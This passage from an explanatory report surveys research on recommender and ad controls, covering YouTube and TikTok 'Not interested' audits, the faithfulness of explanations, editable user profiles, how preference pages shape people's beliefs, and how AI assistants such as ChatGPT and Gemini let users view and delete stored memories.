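The gap is most likely because Liu and colleagues' simulated users were more persistent. They pressed "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage, and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers rejected a few videos each and went on using YouTube normally, so they may have watched similar videos afterwards. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside the video being watched, where the controls had less effect. The simulation therefore gives a better estimate of what the button can do, while Mozilla's study gives a better estimate of what it did for people who used it occasionally.

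The simulated users who removed videos from their watch history deleted nearly everything they had watched on the topic, which significantly reduced its share of the homepage for three of the four topics. This fits the example in which Dana deletes the activity instead of the label. The topic's share rose by 32% for simulated users who only refreshed the page, so it did not fade on its own.

Even the 43% reduction in Mozilla's study is modest in absolute terms. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that 2.3% of later recommendations in the placebo group were too similar to a rejected video. If the 43% applied to that rate, such recommendations would fall from 23 per thousand to about 13, and someone trying to avoid war footage might still see it every day.

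YouTube rejected Mozilla's standard, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. Mozilla acknowledges that one rejection may not justify removing a whole topic. But "Don't recommend channel" is a narrower request, and YouTube did not always follow it. In Mozilla's study, rejected channels made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group and 0.1% among people who had used that control. Some people who used it may have gone back to the channel, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

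Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults and estimated that 44% of YouTube users didn't know about "Not interested", the most effective button in the simulated test. People seem to give more feedback when the button is more visible. Excluding the heaviest users, Mozilla's participants gave feedback 50 times per thousand videos with the extra button and 23 times without it.

### Skipping and rejecting videos on TikTok

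TikTok's main feed relies heavily on how long people watch each video. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could undo what the feed had learned about them. They built up an interest on simulated accounts, then copied each account's viewing history to several new ones so they could treat each copy differently and compare the results.

In the first experiment, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them. Skipping the videos reduced this to 16%. Marking them "Not interested" reduced it to 4.75%, which left the feed statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The researchers then ran 15 more trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten of them, and the other five showed no significant difference.

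The effect did not always last. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and started watching it again. The topic came back significantly in 11 of 15 trials for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 for accounts that had used "Not interested". TikTok may have been right to treat renewed watching as renewed interest, but someone trying to give up betting may watch a betting video in a weak moment and still want TikTok to follow the earlier request.

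Kaplan and colleagues warn that real people may not get such strong results, because the accounts in their study were unusually consistent and had only one interest. People who complain that the button does nothing may be right about their own experience. For *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023), the Polish digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon followed one Facebook user for almost two months and concluded that the buttons for limiting unwanted posts did not work. A single case can't show what the user would have seen without pressing the buttons, but it does show how little change a person may notice.

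### What the effective controls acted on

The results fit a general rule that a control works to the extent that it acts on what drives the output. This can become circular, because outsiders can't see what drives the output and may guess it from which controls work. Some of the YouTube results test the rule more fairly. The video someone is watching obviously influences what YouTube recommends beside it, and rejecting other videos doesn't remove that influence. Consistent with the rule, Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on those recommendations from any control. The rule also fits the effect of blocking channels, which almost eliminated those channels from the homepage but left other channels on the same topic filling 16–24% of it.

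Controls can have some effect even when a platform uses learned models, as YouTube and TikTok both do. A model can treat "Not interested" as strong evidence about what to show next, and Meta could use "See less" in the same way. Castleman and Korolova could not tell whether Meta did this, or which ads had used Advantage+ audience, so their explanation for the weak results is a hypothesis.

To test whether AI-mediated targeting bypasses the "See less" control, researchers could buy parenting ads themselves. Half of the campaigns would be restricted to people with an interest in parenting, and the other half would let Meta's model choose the audience. The researchers would then compare how often each kind of ad reached people who had marked parenting "See less" and people who had not. If "See less" stopped the first kind but not the second, that would be strong evidence of a bypass.

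## What did recommender research learn from explanations and editable profiles?

Researchers who build their own recommenders know what drives the recommendations, whereas outside auditors of Facebook or YouTube can only estimate it. Since at least 2000, researchers have used their own systems to test explanations and editable profiles. They found that a convincing explanation can lead people to expect too much of the recommended item. In some experiments, people who edited their profiles felt more in control but got worse recommendations.

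### What "because you watched" can mean

A film service might recommend a documentary about sled dogs to Dana with the explanation "Because you watched a film about rescue dogs." That may not be the real reason, depending on how the service chose the documentary.

Some services look for people whose past ratings resemble Dana's and recommend what those people liked. The rescue-dog film helped match Dana with them, but so did every other film Dana rated. "People with similar taste liked this" would be a more faithful explanation.

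Other services compare the films themselves, often by checking whether the same people liked both. A simple version multiplies Dana's rating of each watched film by that film's similarity to the new one and adds the results. If Dana gave the rescue-dog film five stars and its similarity is 0.6, it contributes 3 points. A cooking film with four stars and a similarity of 0.2 contributes 0.8, and a travel film with four stars and a similarity of 0.1 contributes 0.4. The rescue-dog film supplies 3 of the 4.2 points, so here the explanation gives the main cause. Deleting that film from Dana's history would lower the score to 1.2.

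A learned model may instead turn Dana's whole history into a long list of numbers and predict from those. A separate program can then search the history for something that resembles the documentary and display it as the reason. The rescue-dog film would seem plausible whether or not the model had relied on it. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) calls such explanations "*post hoc* justifications" and says they often give only a simplified summary of what the algorithm did.

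The service could check by removing the rescue-dog film from Dana's history and running the model again. If the model no longer recommends the documentary, the film was a cause. If it still does, the result is less clear, because Dana may have watched two dog films, either of which would have been enough to produce the recommendation.

### What explanations are for

Companies don't always want faithful explanations. Tintarev and Masthoff's *Explaining Recommendations* identifies seven possible benefits of an explanation, and their *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012) treats these as aims that can be incompatible.

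| Aim | What a successful explanation does |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Shows how the system works |
| Scrutability | Helps people tell the system that it is wrong |
| Trust | Makes people more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Helps people make good decisions |
| Persuasiveness | Makes people more likely to try or buy the item |
| Efficiency | Helps people decide faster |
| Satisfaction | Makes the system more pleasant to use |

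If a shop recommends dog food to Dana, who has no dog, "because you bought a dog bed", Dana can see the mistake and correct it. The explanation also gives Dana a good reason to ignore the recommendation. "Popular with shoppers like you" might sell more dog food, but it would hide the mistake.

In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) measured how well explanations persuade people to see a film. They showed 78 users of MovieLens, a film recommender, 21 kinds of explanation and asked how likely each one made them to see the recommended film. A simple bar chart of how people with similar taste had rated the film did best, and some of the more complicated displays did worse than no explanation. The participants didn't go on to watch the films, so the experiment could not show whether the chart would lead people to films they enjoy.

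Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tested this more directly with a book recommender, in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion*. They hid each book's title and author, showed people only an explanation and asked how much they expected to like the book. People then read a description of the book and rated it again. Those who had seen a chart of similar readers' ratings, much like Herlocker and colleagues' winning display, tended to give a higher rating the first time than the second. When the explanation listed matching keywords, or the person's own earlier ratings that had most influenced the recommendation, the two ratings were closer on average. Because people gave the second rating without reading the book, it only roughly measures whether they had chosen well.

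Some recent work still relies on people's impressions to evaluate explanations. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) had participants rate language models' explanations of film recommendations from 1 to 5 on measures such as transparency, scrutability and persuasiveness. These ratings show how transparent an explanation seems, but they can't show whether it is faithful, because a well-written false reason might also get a 5.

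### A news site that got worse when people edited their profiles

Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007), in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, expected that letting people edit their profiles would help. Their news site, YourNews, built a profile of up to 100 weighted keywords from the articles a person had opened, and recommended articles with similar keywords. People could see their keywords, remove any of them with a click and add new ones. These edits changed the profile that the site used for recommendations, and the recommendations updated at once.

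Ten graduate students used the site in two sessions to collect news on school security and food contamination. Each student used the editable version for one subject and an ordinary version, which hid the profile, for the other. The researchers rated 456 articles for relevance, then calculated what share of the top 20 recommendations was relevant. In the second session, that share averaged more than 90% for the ordinary version. The table shows the results for the editable version.

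| Subject | Keywords added | Keywords removed | Relevant articles in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School security | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| School security | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| School security | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| School security | 3 | 4 | 84% |
| School security | 1 | 15 | 30% |
| Food contamination | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 67% |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 61% |
| Food contamination | 4 | 5 | 61% |
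| Food contamination | 1 | 4 | 52% |

People who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. Ahn and colleagues estimate that removing a keyword did about four times as much harm as adding one, but the estimate comes from only ten people, and one student who removed 15 keywords has a large influence on it. Without that student, the scores for school security range only from 84% to 100%. Bad recommendations may also have prompted some of the editing, since that student's score was already below 40% early in the second session.

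The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because the researchers assigned the versions at random. The students' own work was also worse with the editable version. With it, 75% of the passages they collected were relevant, compared with 87% with the ordinary version. They covered 60% of the main events for food contamination, compared with 75% with the ordinary version, and 71% for school security, compared with 78%.

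### Why editing did harm

A keyword can help a recommender find relevant articles even if it doesn't name one of the user's interests. "Spinach" was one of the most heavily weighted keywords in a food-contamination profile because spinach had caused an E. coli outbreak. Someone who read the list as a description of their tastes might delete "spinach" and lose articles about the outbreak. Ahn and colleagues don't report why people removed particular words, so we don't know whether anyone deleted a word for this reason.

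They do suggest two general reasons. People may have been unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones, so seeing the results immediately did not teach them which edits worked. The students also complained that the site kept recommending news they had already read, and some may have deleted keywords to push those articles down the list. That would lower the relevance score even if the student was glad to see the old articles go. But these deletions can't be the whole explanation, because the students who could edit also missed more of the main events.

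People still seemed to like the editable version. They rated their overall experience with it 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper describes 5 as "not at all" but treats higher scores as better, so the printed scale is probably reversed.) In interviews, many students said they felt more in control but had expected their edits to change more.

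Other news studies from the period were also discouraging. Ahn and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Waern in which editing improved incomplete or bad profiles but usually harmed good ones. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007) tested another news site with an editable profile and also advised caution.

### When control helped

Giving people control has helped in other settings. Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Koenemann and Belkin, in which people did 15% better at searching when they could see and change the extra terms the system had added to their query. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets people type requests such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". The system predicts whether the person would approve of each item given the request, and adds that prediction to the signals the recommender already uses.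 In a study of 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, people felt more in control and more satisfied, without becoming less engaged.

These results don't contradict the news studies, partly because they measure different things. Ahn and colleagues' students also felt more in control, so the Letterboxd result can't prove that the recommendations improved. The search study measured performance, so its result is harder to dismiss. It probably differs from the news studies because a searcher knows what they are looking for and can judge whether a term fits, while someone editing a profile has to guess how each keyword affects a statistical model. If so, people should do better when they add a request in their own words than when they correct a list the system made for its own use, though none of these experiments compared the two directly.

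### Profiles that the recommender reads

Another remedy is to write the profile in a form that the person can read and the recommender can use. *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) described each person's taste in sentences built from templates, such as "You don't like [one kind of film] unless [it is also another kind]". People could remove parts of these sentences but not write their own. These readable profiles produced recommendations about as good as those from traditional methods that rely on similar users' ratings.

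Radlinski and colleagues went further, proposing a recommender whose only information about a person would be a short summary of their tastes. A language model would write the summary, and the person could change it freely. By design, the summary would show the person everything the recommender used about them.

In the paper's invented example, a film fan likes *The Shawshank Redemption* and dislikes *The Hangover*. The system infers that the fan likes films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies. The fan corrects it, explaining that the real objection is to "drunken behaviour" and that "more refined romantic comedies" are fine. The new recommendations include *Roman Holiday*. With only a delete button, the fan could have removed the dislike of romantic comedies but not explained the real objection.

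However, a short summary would not list every film a person had seen, so a recommender would need a separate record to avoid repeats, and the summary would no longer be the whole profile. A summary can also omit dislikes. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) generated profiles from people's reviews, which averaged four stars out of five, and the vast majority of the profiles contained only positive preferences.

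Explanations can be wrong even when the summary drives the recommendation. In a small trial, Radlinski and colleagues gave LaMDA, a Google language model, requests in plain language. When they asked for films in which the murderer is involved from the beginning, it recommended *Se7en* and explained that the killer "is revealed from the beginning", but the film reveals him much later. The model wrote the title before the reason, so the reason could not have led it to pick the film.

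### Asking for less and getting more

Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested in *SteerEval* whether recommenders follow edits to such profiles. They wrote profiles from the viewing histories of MovieLens users and added a request for more or less of a topic. The topics were 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". The recommender ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the topic. Across all pairs of one film that fitted the topic and one that didn't, the researchers measured how often the fitting film ranked higher. A random order would give 50%. The table shows how much the requests changed this figure.

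| How the recommender ranked films | Request for more | Request for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model predicted a rating | +4.8 points | −2.7 points |
| Similarity between profile and film description | +6.4 points | +4.7 points |
| Language model, told which films fitted the topic | +13.0 points | −16.8 points |

The similarity method recommended more films on a topic in response to requests for fewer. This method converts the profile and each film's description into lists of numbers and compares them. The sentence "The user does not want to see Mystery movies" contains the word "Mystery", which probably made the profile more similar to mystery films than if the user had not mentioned them.

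The language model usually moved films in the requested direction, ranking them higher for 89 of the 94 topics when asked for more and lower for 76 when asked for less. But the changes were small, especially for content warnings. A request to avoid films in which the dog dies changed the figure by only 0.1 points. The model mostly lacked information about which films the warnings applied to, since the request worked much better when the researchers supplied it.

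These figures leave out another 53 content warnings that the model often misread or refused to process. They also come from a small 2024 model with no special training, so a recommender built on a 2026 model would probably do better. The test used no human editors, so it shows what happens after someone writes a clear request, but not how many people would write one.

Newer designs are meant to connect readable profiles to recommenders already in use. *CLEAR* (2026) links each written interest to supporting evidence and updates the recommendations when someone edits the profile. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) describes a profile that developers can attach to existing recommenders, and warns that such profiles may reveal sensitive preferences. If the existing recommender still uses its own hidden record of a person's behaviour, the written profile is again only part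 of what determines the recommendations.

### TikTok's reasons and Instagram's topics

Some large platforms now explain why they recommend posts and let users edit the topics used for recommendations. TikTok introduced a tool to help people understand "why a particular video has been recommended to them", according to an announcement quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested the tool with automated accounts. They controlled everything the accounts did, so they could check TikTok's statements about that activity without knowing how its recommender worked.

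TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, though that account had never commented on anything. Andreou and colleagues, by contrast, had found no false reasons stated as fact in Facebook's ad explanations. TikTok's explanations also always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country".

The 34% comes from one account, so it doesn't show how often TikTok's explanations are wrong in general. For someone who comments a lot, the same explanation might accurately describe their activity but still not be why TikTok chose the video, and this check would miss the error. The result may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings did not stay valid for long.

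Instagram's "Your Algorithm" looks more like the editable summaries that Radlinski and colleagues proposed. People see an AI-generated summary of their interests and can type in topics they want more or less of. A post recommended because of one of these interests carries a label such as "From Running". In Net Influencer's *Instagram Launches 'Your Algorithm' Tool For Reels Content Customization*, Tessa Lyons, an Instagram vice president, says that the summary is based on people's activity and that they can remove anything it gets wrong. The feature began with Reels, Instagram's short videos, in the United States in December 2025. By June 2026 it covered the main feed and the Explore page and was available worldwide in English, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated).

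Instagram describes the topics as "influencing" recommendations, so the recommender may use other signals too. If the recommender also learns directly from what people watch, someone who removes "Running" might stop seeing posts labelled "From Running" but still get running videos without the label.

Nobody seems to have tested this independently yet, and Instagram's announcement gives no figures on accuracy or on the effect of edits. Researchers could test it using Kaplan and colleagues' method of copying TikTok accounts. They could remove "Running" from half of the copies and count all the running videos that followed, with or without a label. They would need to keep counting for several weeks, in case the topic came back as it sometimes did in Kaplan and colleagues' study.

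## What did people come to believe after seeing their profiles?

A preference page can change what people believe about a platform even if they never edit an entry. Many Google users became less worried after reading the interests Google had assigned to them, although the list showed only part of what Google knew. In other studies, people made excuses for wrong entries, and targeted ads changed how people saw themselves.

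### Less worried after reading the list

In 2021, Farke, Balash and colleagues reported on 153 people who looked through Google's My Activity page, a record of their searches, videos and other activity. Afterwards, people were less concerned about Google's data collection and saw more benefit in it. The researchers suspected this was because the page showed what Google had collected but not how it used the data.

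*How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* tested this idea with 170 Americans in May 2022. Each person saw up to nine of their own past activities on Google Search, YouTube and Google Maps, and guessed which advertising interests Google would infer from them. The 133 people who had ad personalization turned on then had to look at the interests Google had actually inferred about them for at least 30 seconds. Participants rated their concern and perceived benefit at the start, after guessing, and after seeing the actual list.

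The guessing task made no significant difference to concern, which fell for 27 people and rose for 29. After the real list, it fell for 46 people, rose for 12 and stayed the same for 75. The researchers class this as a moderate effect (0.39). Perceived benefit did not change significantly. (The paper also gives 46 falls and 12 rises for benefit, but such lopsided numbers would hardly produce a non-significant result, so this is probably a copying error.)

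The study had no control group, so it can't prove that the list caused the fall in concern. The researchers also changed the question, asking the first two times about the amount of information Google collects and the last time about the interests Google had assigned. Someone who worries more about a record of all their searches than about a list of hobbies might report less concern the last time without having changed their mind.

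Farke and colleagues explain the fall in concern with the "generic paradox", in which people see that each entry is broad and harmless but overlook how much the entries reveal together. The guessing task supports this, because people often expected specific labels, such as "Minecraft" or "Taylor Swift Red". For people with personalization on, only 27% of the labels they chose were on their Google page. But in written answers after seeing the list, only ten people called the interests generic, while 21 were less concerned because the interests were wrong. Mistakes may therefore have reassured people at least as much as broad labels did.

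### Was the reassurance justified?

The median participant had 180 interests, which together can reveal much more than any one of them. Farke and colleagues note that 33 bits are enough to single out one person in the world. A fact true of half the population supplies one bit because it halves the number of people who fit, and halving eight billion 33 times leaves about one person. Interests overlap, so it would take more than 33 of them, but 180 could well be enough. Google already knows whose account it is, so this matters most if another company obtains the list.

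Thirty seconds was also too short to read all 180 entries. At three seconds each, a person would get through ten. Participants could look for longer, but the median time for the whole study was only 16 to 17 minutes.

Google's page probably showed even careful readers only part of their profiles. The experiments by Datta and colleagues and the tracking study by Reitinger and colleagues both suggest that it left out sensitive information. The page also didn't show the searches and locations behind the interests, so it gave people little reason to worry less about how much Google collects.

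Some of the reassurance may still have been reasonable. People sometimes imagine more tracking than there is. In an earlier study of Twitter users, a few participants believed that advertisers secretly record phone conversations. Someone who expected Google to know everything and then found a list full of mistakes may have ended up with a more realistic view. Farke and colleagues measured people's concern, but not whether their beliefs were correct.

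### Excuses for wrong entries

People don't always treat a wrong entry as a mistake. Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising*, interviewed 32 people from the San Francisco area for 1.5 to 3 hours each. Participants looked at the explanations on their own ads and the list of interests on their Facebook preference page. None had seen their list before. They then used Facebook's advertising tools to target an ad at people like themselves.

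Twenty-three of the 32 people tried to explain entries that seemed wrong. One could not think why Facebook had listed "Minneapolis", then suggested it was because he liked the musician Prince, who was from the area. Seven people blamed themselves for reasons such as not giving Facebook enough information.

The guess about Prince may have been right, since nobody in the study could see how Facebook had chosen the interest. Eslami and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, in which people tried to justify an algorithm's random results. That study is stronger evidence that people trust algorithms too much, because there was no reason behind the results for people to find.

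People sometimes even liked entries that were wrong. A 30-year-old whom Facebook had labelled a baby boomer guessed that it saw her as a mature, business-minded woman. She knew her own age, so she enjoyed the label more than she believed it.

Rader, Hautea and Munasinghe (2020), in *I Have a Narrow Thought Process*, found similar excuses among people who saw what Facebook and Google had inferred about them. If an inference didn't fit their behaviour, they attributed it to a family member, decided it was out of date, or thought it would fit anyone with similar demographics. They judged inferences by what they remembered doing on the platform, which is a poor test of an inference based partly on other people's behaviour, because the person may have nothing to remember.

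Participants in Eslami and colleagues' study at first excused the mistakes they found, but began to doubt the advertising algorithms as they found more. By the end, 26 had concluded that the algorithms were less perceptive and powerful than they had thought. One worked out that Facebook had probably listed "Kayaking" because of the travel app Kayak. Someone who looks at the page for only a minute might excuse the mistakes without coming to doubt the algorithms, though the study did not test shorter visits.

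Eslami and colleagues consider this disillusionment more realistic, and found that it often eased people's fears. But people could also become too disillusioned. In Caravaca and colleagues' audit, the interests advertisers used on Facebook were much more relevant than the full list, and a learned model can choose ads well without using the listed interests. The participant who found "Kayaking" had good evidence that the list was poor, but much weaker evidence that Facebook was bad at choosing ads.

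Explanations may not solve this problem. In *Explanations as Mechanisms for Supporting Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), explanations made people more aware of how a system worked and helped them judge whether it was biased, but were less helpful for judging whether its output was correct.

### The explanations Twitter users wanted

To find out what people think of fuller explanations, Wei, Stamos and colleagues (2020), in *What Twitter Knows*, had 231 Twitter users download their advertising data. The files listed the ads Twitter had shown each person in the previous 90 days, with the targeting criteria the person had matched. The researchers used this data to write detailed explanations for real ads, picking those that had used the most kinds of targeting.

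The researchers compared six explanations. One copied Twitter's, which usually gave only an interest and a location, and another copied Facebook's. Three gave much more detail, and a control gave no targeting information. The most detailed one, which they called "Creepy", also listed information such as the person's device and IP address, and used firmer wording ("you are" instead of "you may"). The table covers three of the explanations and shows how many of the 193 people who saw all six agreed with two statements about each.

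| Explanation | "Useful" | "More concerned about my online privacy" |
|---|---|---|
| Control, with no targeting information | 31.3% | 28.2% |
| Twitter's | 48.8% | 34.8% |
| "Creepy" | 78.6% | 77.2% |

Many people wanted the explanation that raised their concern. When asked about all the ads they saw on Twitter, 68.8% said they would like an explanation similar to "Creepy", compared with 39.8% for Twitter's own. The percentage who wanted "Creepy" and the percentage who found that it raised their concern add up to 146%, so at least 46% must be in both groups.

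The explanation with no information caused the least concern, even though it came with heavily targeted ads, but the difference between it and Twitter's explanation was not statistically significant. The firmer wording of the "Creepy" explanation may account for some of the extra concern it caused. About half the participants (52.4%) said that something was missing or unclear in Twitter's explanation. The others did not, even though Twitter's explanation left out most of the ways advertisers had targeted them.

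Even a true explanation can be hard to understand. In one study, 96.4% of people gave a wrong or only partly correct answer when asked what targeting with an uploaded customer list meant. Most mistakenly thought it relied only on what people did online.

Wei and colleagues also found that people were more comfortable with a piece of targeting information if they thought it was accurate (a correlation of 0.61). In the Google study, mistakes reassured people, but they were answering a different question, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Someone might dislike getting ads based on a false interest in pets and also be relieved that Google knows so little.

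### When honesty costs clicks

A platform has less reason to explain its ads fully if the explanations make the ads less effective. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad? The Effect of Ad Transparency on Ad Effectiveness*, argue that this depends on which practices an explanation reveals. People have expectations about how their information should move between parties, and an explanation makes an ad less effective if it reveals that a company violated those expectations. One factor is whether the company got the information on the website where the ad appears.

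Revealing an acceptable practice can help the company. In two field studies of trusted loyalty programmes, doing so made people more likely to click on recommended items, according to Boston University's *Can online ad transparency enhance ad effectiveness?*

Suppose a pet shop recommends dog food to Dana because Dana bought a dog bed there. Giving that reason might increase sales. If the shop had instead based the recommendation on a record it bought of Dana's purchases elsewhere, admitting this might put Dana off. A shop that cared only about sales would therefore explain the first recommendation but not the second. Everything it told customers could be true, but they would think too favourably of how it used their data.

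This argument is about incentives, and the experiments can't show why Facebook or Google left out particular reasons. Wei and colleagues suspect a similar conflict of interest because some of their more useful explanations reduced people's trust in the advertiser.

### Ads that change how people see themselves

Targeted ads can also affect people's beliefs about themselves. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) argues that when people know a company chose an ad because of their browsing, they treat the ad as a label for the kind of person the company thinks they are. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers compare this to a classic study in which people who were called "charitable" after donating were more likely to donate again.

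In one experiment, people felt more environmentally conscious after seeing an ad for a "green" product that they knew was based on their browsing, according to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*. Across four studies, targeted ads changed how people saw themselves, which in turn affected what they intended to buy. Summers and colleagues report that this happened only when the targeting was at least moderately accurate. An absurd label would therefore probably have no such effect.

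*Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%*, a blog post about the research, reports that telling people an ad was targeted at them because of their online activity raised their intention to buy by 17%, compared with the same ad without that information. This figure measures what people said they would buy, not how much their self-image changed.

A preference page labels people more openly than an ad does, so it might have a similar effect, but these experiments tested only ads. If it does, audits that ask people to rate their listed interests could overstate the profiles' accuracy. Suppose a platform lists "Green living" for Dana, who recycles but has never thought much about the environment. Dana reads the entry, feels a little more like an environmentalist and gives it four stars. Researchers can avoid this by asking people about their interests without first showing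 them the list, as Kmetty and Németh did with music.

### True entries, false impressions

Even a list with no mistakes can leave someone with a less accurate picture of the system than they had before. Suppose Google has drawn ten conclusions about Dana, two of them sensitive, and shows only the other eight. Dana had guessed that three were sensitive, but after reading the list decides that none are. Dana's guess was off by one before and is now off by two.

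The same list would have reduced Dana's error from four to two if Dana had first guessed that six were sensitive. If Dana had known that Google leaves sensitive conclusions off the page, Dana would have had no reason to change the guess after seeing the list. Whether a partial list misleads people therefore depends on what they believed before seeing it and whether they think it is complete.

Studies have measured the omissions and the fall in concern separately, but they did not follow the same people through the whole process and compare their beliefs with the truth. The claim that Google's page falsely reassured people is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

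Showing people more about tracking can also make their beliefs more accurate. Farke and colleagues cite a field study by Weinshel and colleagues (2019), who built a browser extension that showed people how companies tracked them and what those companies could infer. Afterwards, participants understood tracking better and were more likely to take action. Unlike Google, these researchers did not depend on advertising for their income.

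Some people prefer an explanation that omits some of the information used to target them. In one of Eslami and colleagues' tasks, a participant targeted an ad by age, interest in music, income and home rental, then wrote an explanation that mentioned only age and interest in music. He did not want an advertiser to tell him that it knew his income. But he knew what he had left out, and people reading a platform's explanation usually don't know what is missing.

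A platform could leave out such details and still tell people what kinds of information it had omitted. One of Wei and colleagues' explanations came close to this by listing the kinds of targeting an advertiser could use and marking the ones the advertiser had used. It was the only one of the six that people trusted significantly more than Twitter's own explanation.

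## What do AI assistants show users about themselves, and how accurate is it?

By late 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all let users read and delete at least some of the information stored about them. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary can leave things out. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) collected memories from ChatGPT's older system and found that about nine in ten followed from the user's history. They did not ask users whether the memories were true.

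### From a list of memories to a summary

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of "saved memories", such as a planned trip or a dietary preference. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats in April 2025, using a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming". From then on, the list showed only part of what could affect an answer.

In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of dreaming that can replace the list. It combines information from many conversations, revises it over time and gives users a memory summary to review. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. According to Thurrott, OpenAI said the older memories often became out of date, could contradict one another and relied on users to update them. Some users can switch back to the list.

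The summary is incomplete by design. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026, the summary can leave out less relevant details, anything "unsuitable for the summary", and information from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Besides past chats, ChatGPT can draw on files, connected apps such as Gmail, and instructions the user has written. OpenAI does not define "unsuitable". If the word covers sensitive details, someone who hasn't read the help page could see a harmless summary and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT remembered nothing sensitive.

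ChatGPT also has an equivalent of the ad explanation, a list called "Sources" that may appear under an answer and shows which past chats, saved memories, files or emails contributed to it. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped the answer. A listed source may also have made no difference. If Dana asks for a hotel and Sources lists a chat about dog beds, Dana could test whether that chat affected the answer by deleting it and asking again. Dana would have to ask several times, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

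Neither display covers the internal user model, the information about a user encoded in a language model's activations during a conversation.

### What each correction changes

Suppose Dana asks ChatGPT which dog bed to buy for a friend, and ChatGPT wrongly saves the memory "Has a dog". Dana can respond in several ways, and OpenAI describes a different result for each.

| What Dana does | What changes | What can remain |
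|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the dog less often | The original chat, file or email |
| Deletes the saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions of the dog in past chats |
| Deletes the chat | The chat is gone | The separate saved memory |
| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT loses access to the emails | Past chats that used their content |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | ChatGPT deletes what the summary shows and stops using memory | Past chats |

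To remove the dog completely, Dana would have to delete the saved memory and the chat where the dog first came up, and also check the summary, other chats (including archived ones), files and connected apps. The changes may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If Dana turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from any remaining chats.

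This resembles deleting "Pets" from an ad profile while the platform keeps the activity data behind it, but Dana can find and delete most of the underlying records, and OpenAI lists where to look. Still, someone who wants to correct one mistake may not expect to search five places.

"Don't mention this again" could also make mistakes harder to notice. If ChatGPT stopped mentioning the dog but still favoured dog-friendly hotels, Dana would be less likely to find out that it was still using the wrong information. The option may do more than hide the information, though, because OpenAI says it changes how ChatGPT personalizes answers.

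After a user turns memory off, OpenAI may still use remembered information for limited safety and security purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

### Gemini, Claude and Copilot

The other three assistants offer similar pages, but deleting a chat affects them differently. The table describes the consumer versions unless otherwise noted.

| Assistant | What users see | Stated limits | What they can change | After they delete a chat |
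|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary or list, and sources under some answers | Both the summary and the sources may be incomplete | Correct or delete entries | A separate saved memory may remain |
| Gemini | A summary, and sometimes references to connected sources | Gemini may not name the connected sources it used | Add, correct or delete details | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize |
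| Claude | A list of topics, and citations to past chats | By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics | Edit or delete each topic | Memories made from the chat remain |
| Copilot | A list of saved memories | The list does not cover activity on other Microsoft services | Delete one memory or all of them | Saved memories remain (work version) |

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells people that they can also see their summary by asking Gemini, "What do you know about me?" Information from connected apps is harder to remove. If someone deletes an email from Gmail, Gemini may keep using information from that email for days. Google's instructions for deleting something Gemini saved from a connected app start with deleting every chat that contains it. Google promises only that Gemini "will try to" reference the connected sources behind an answer, and suggests asking for them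 if it doesn't.

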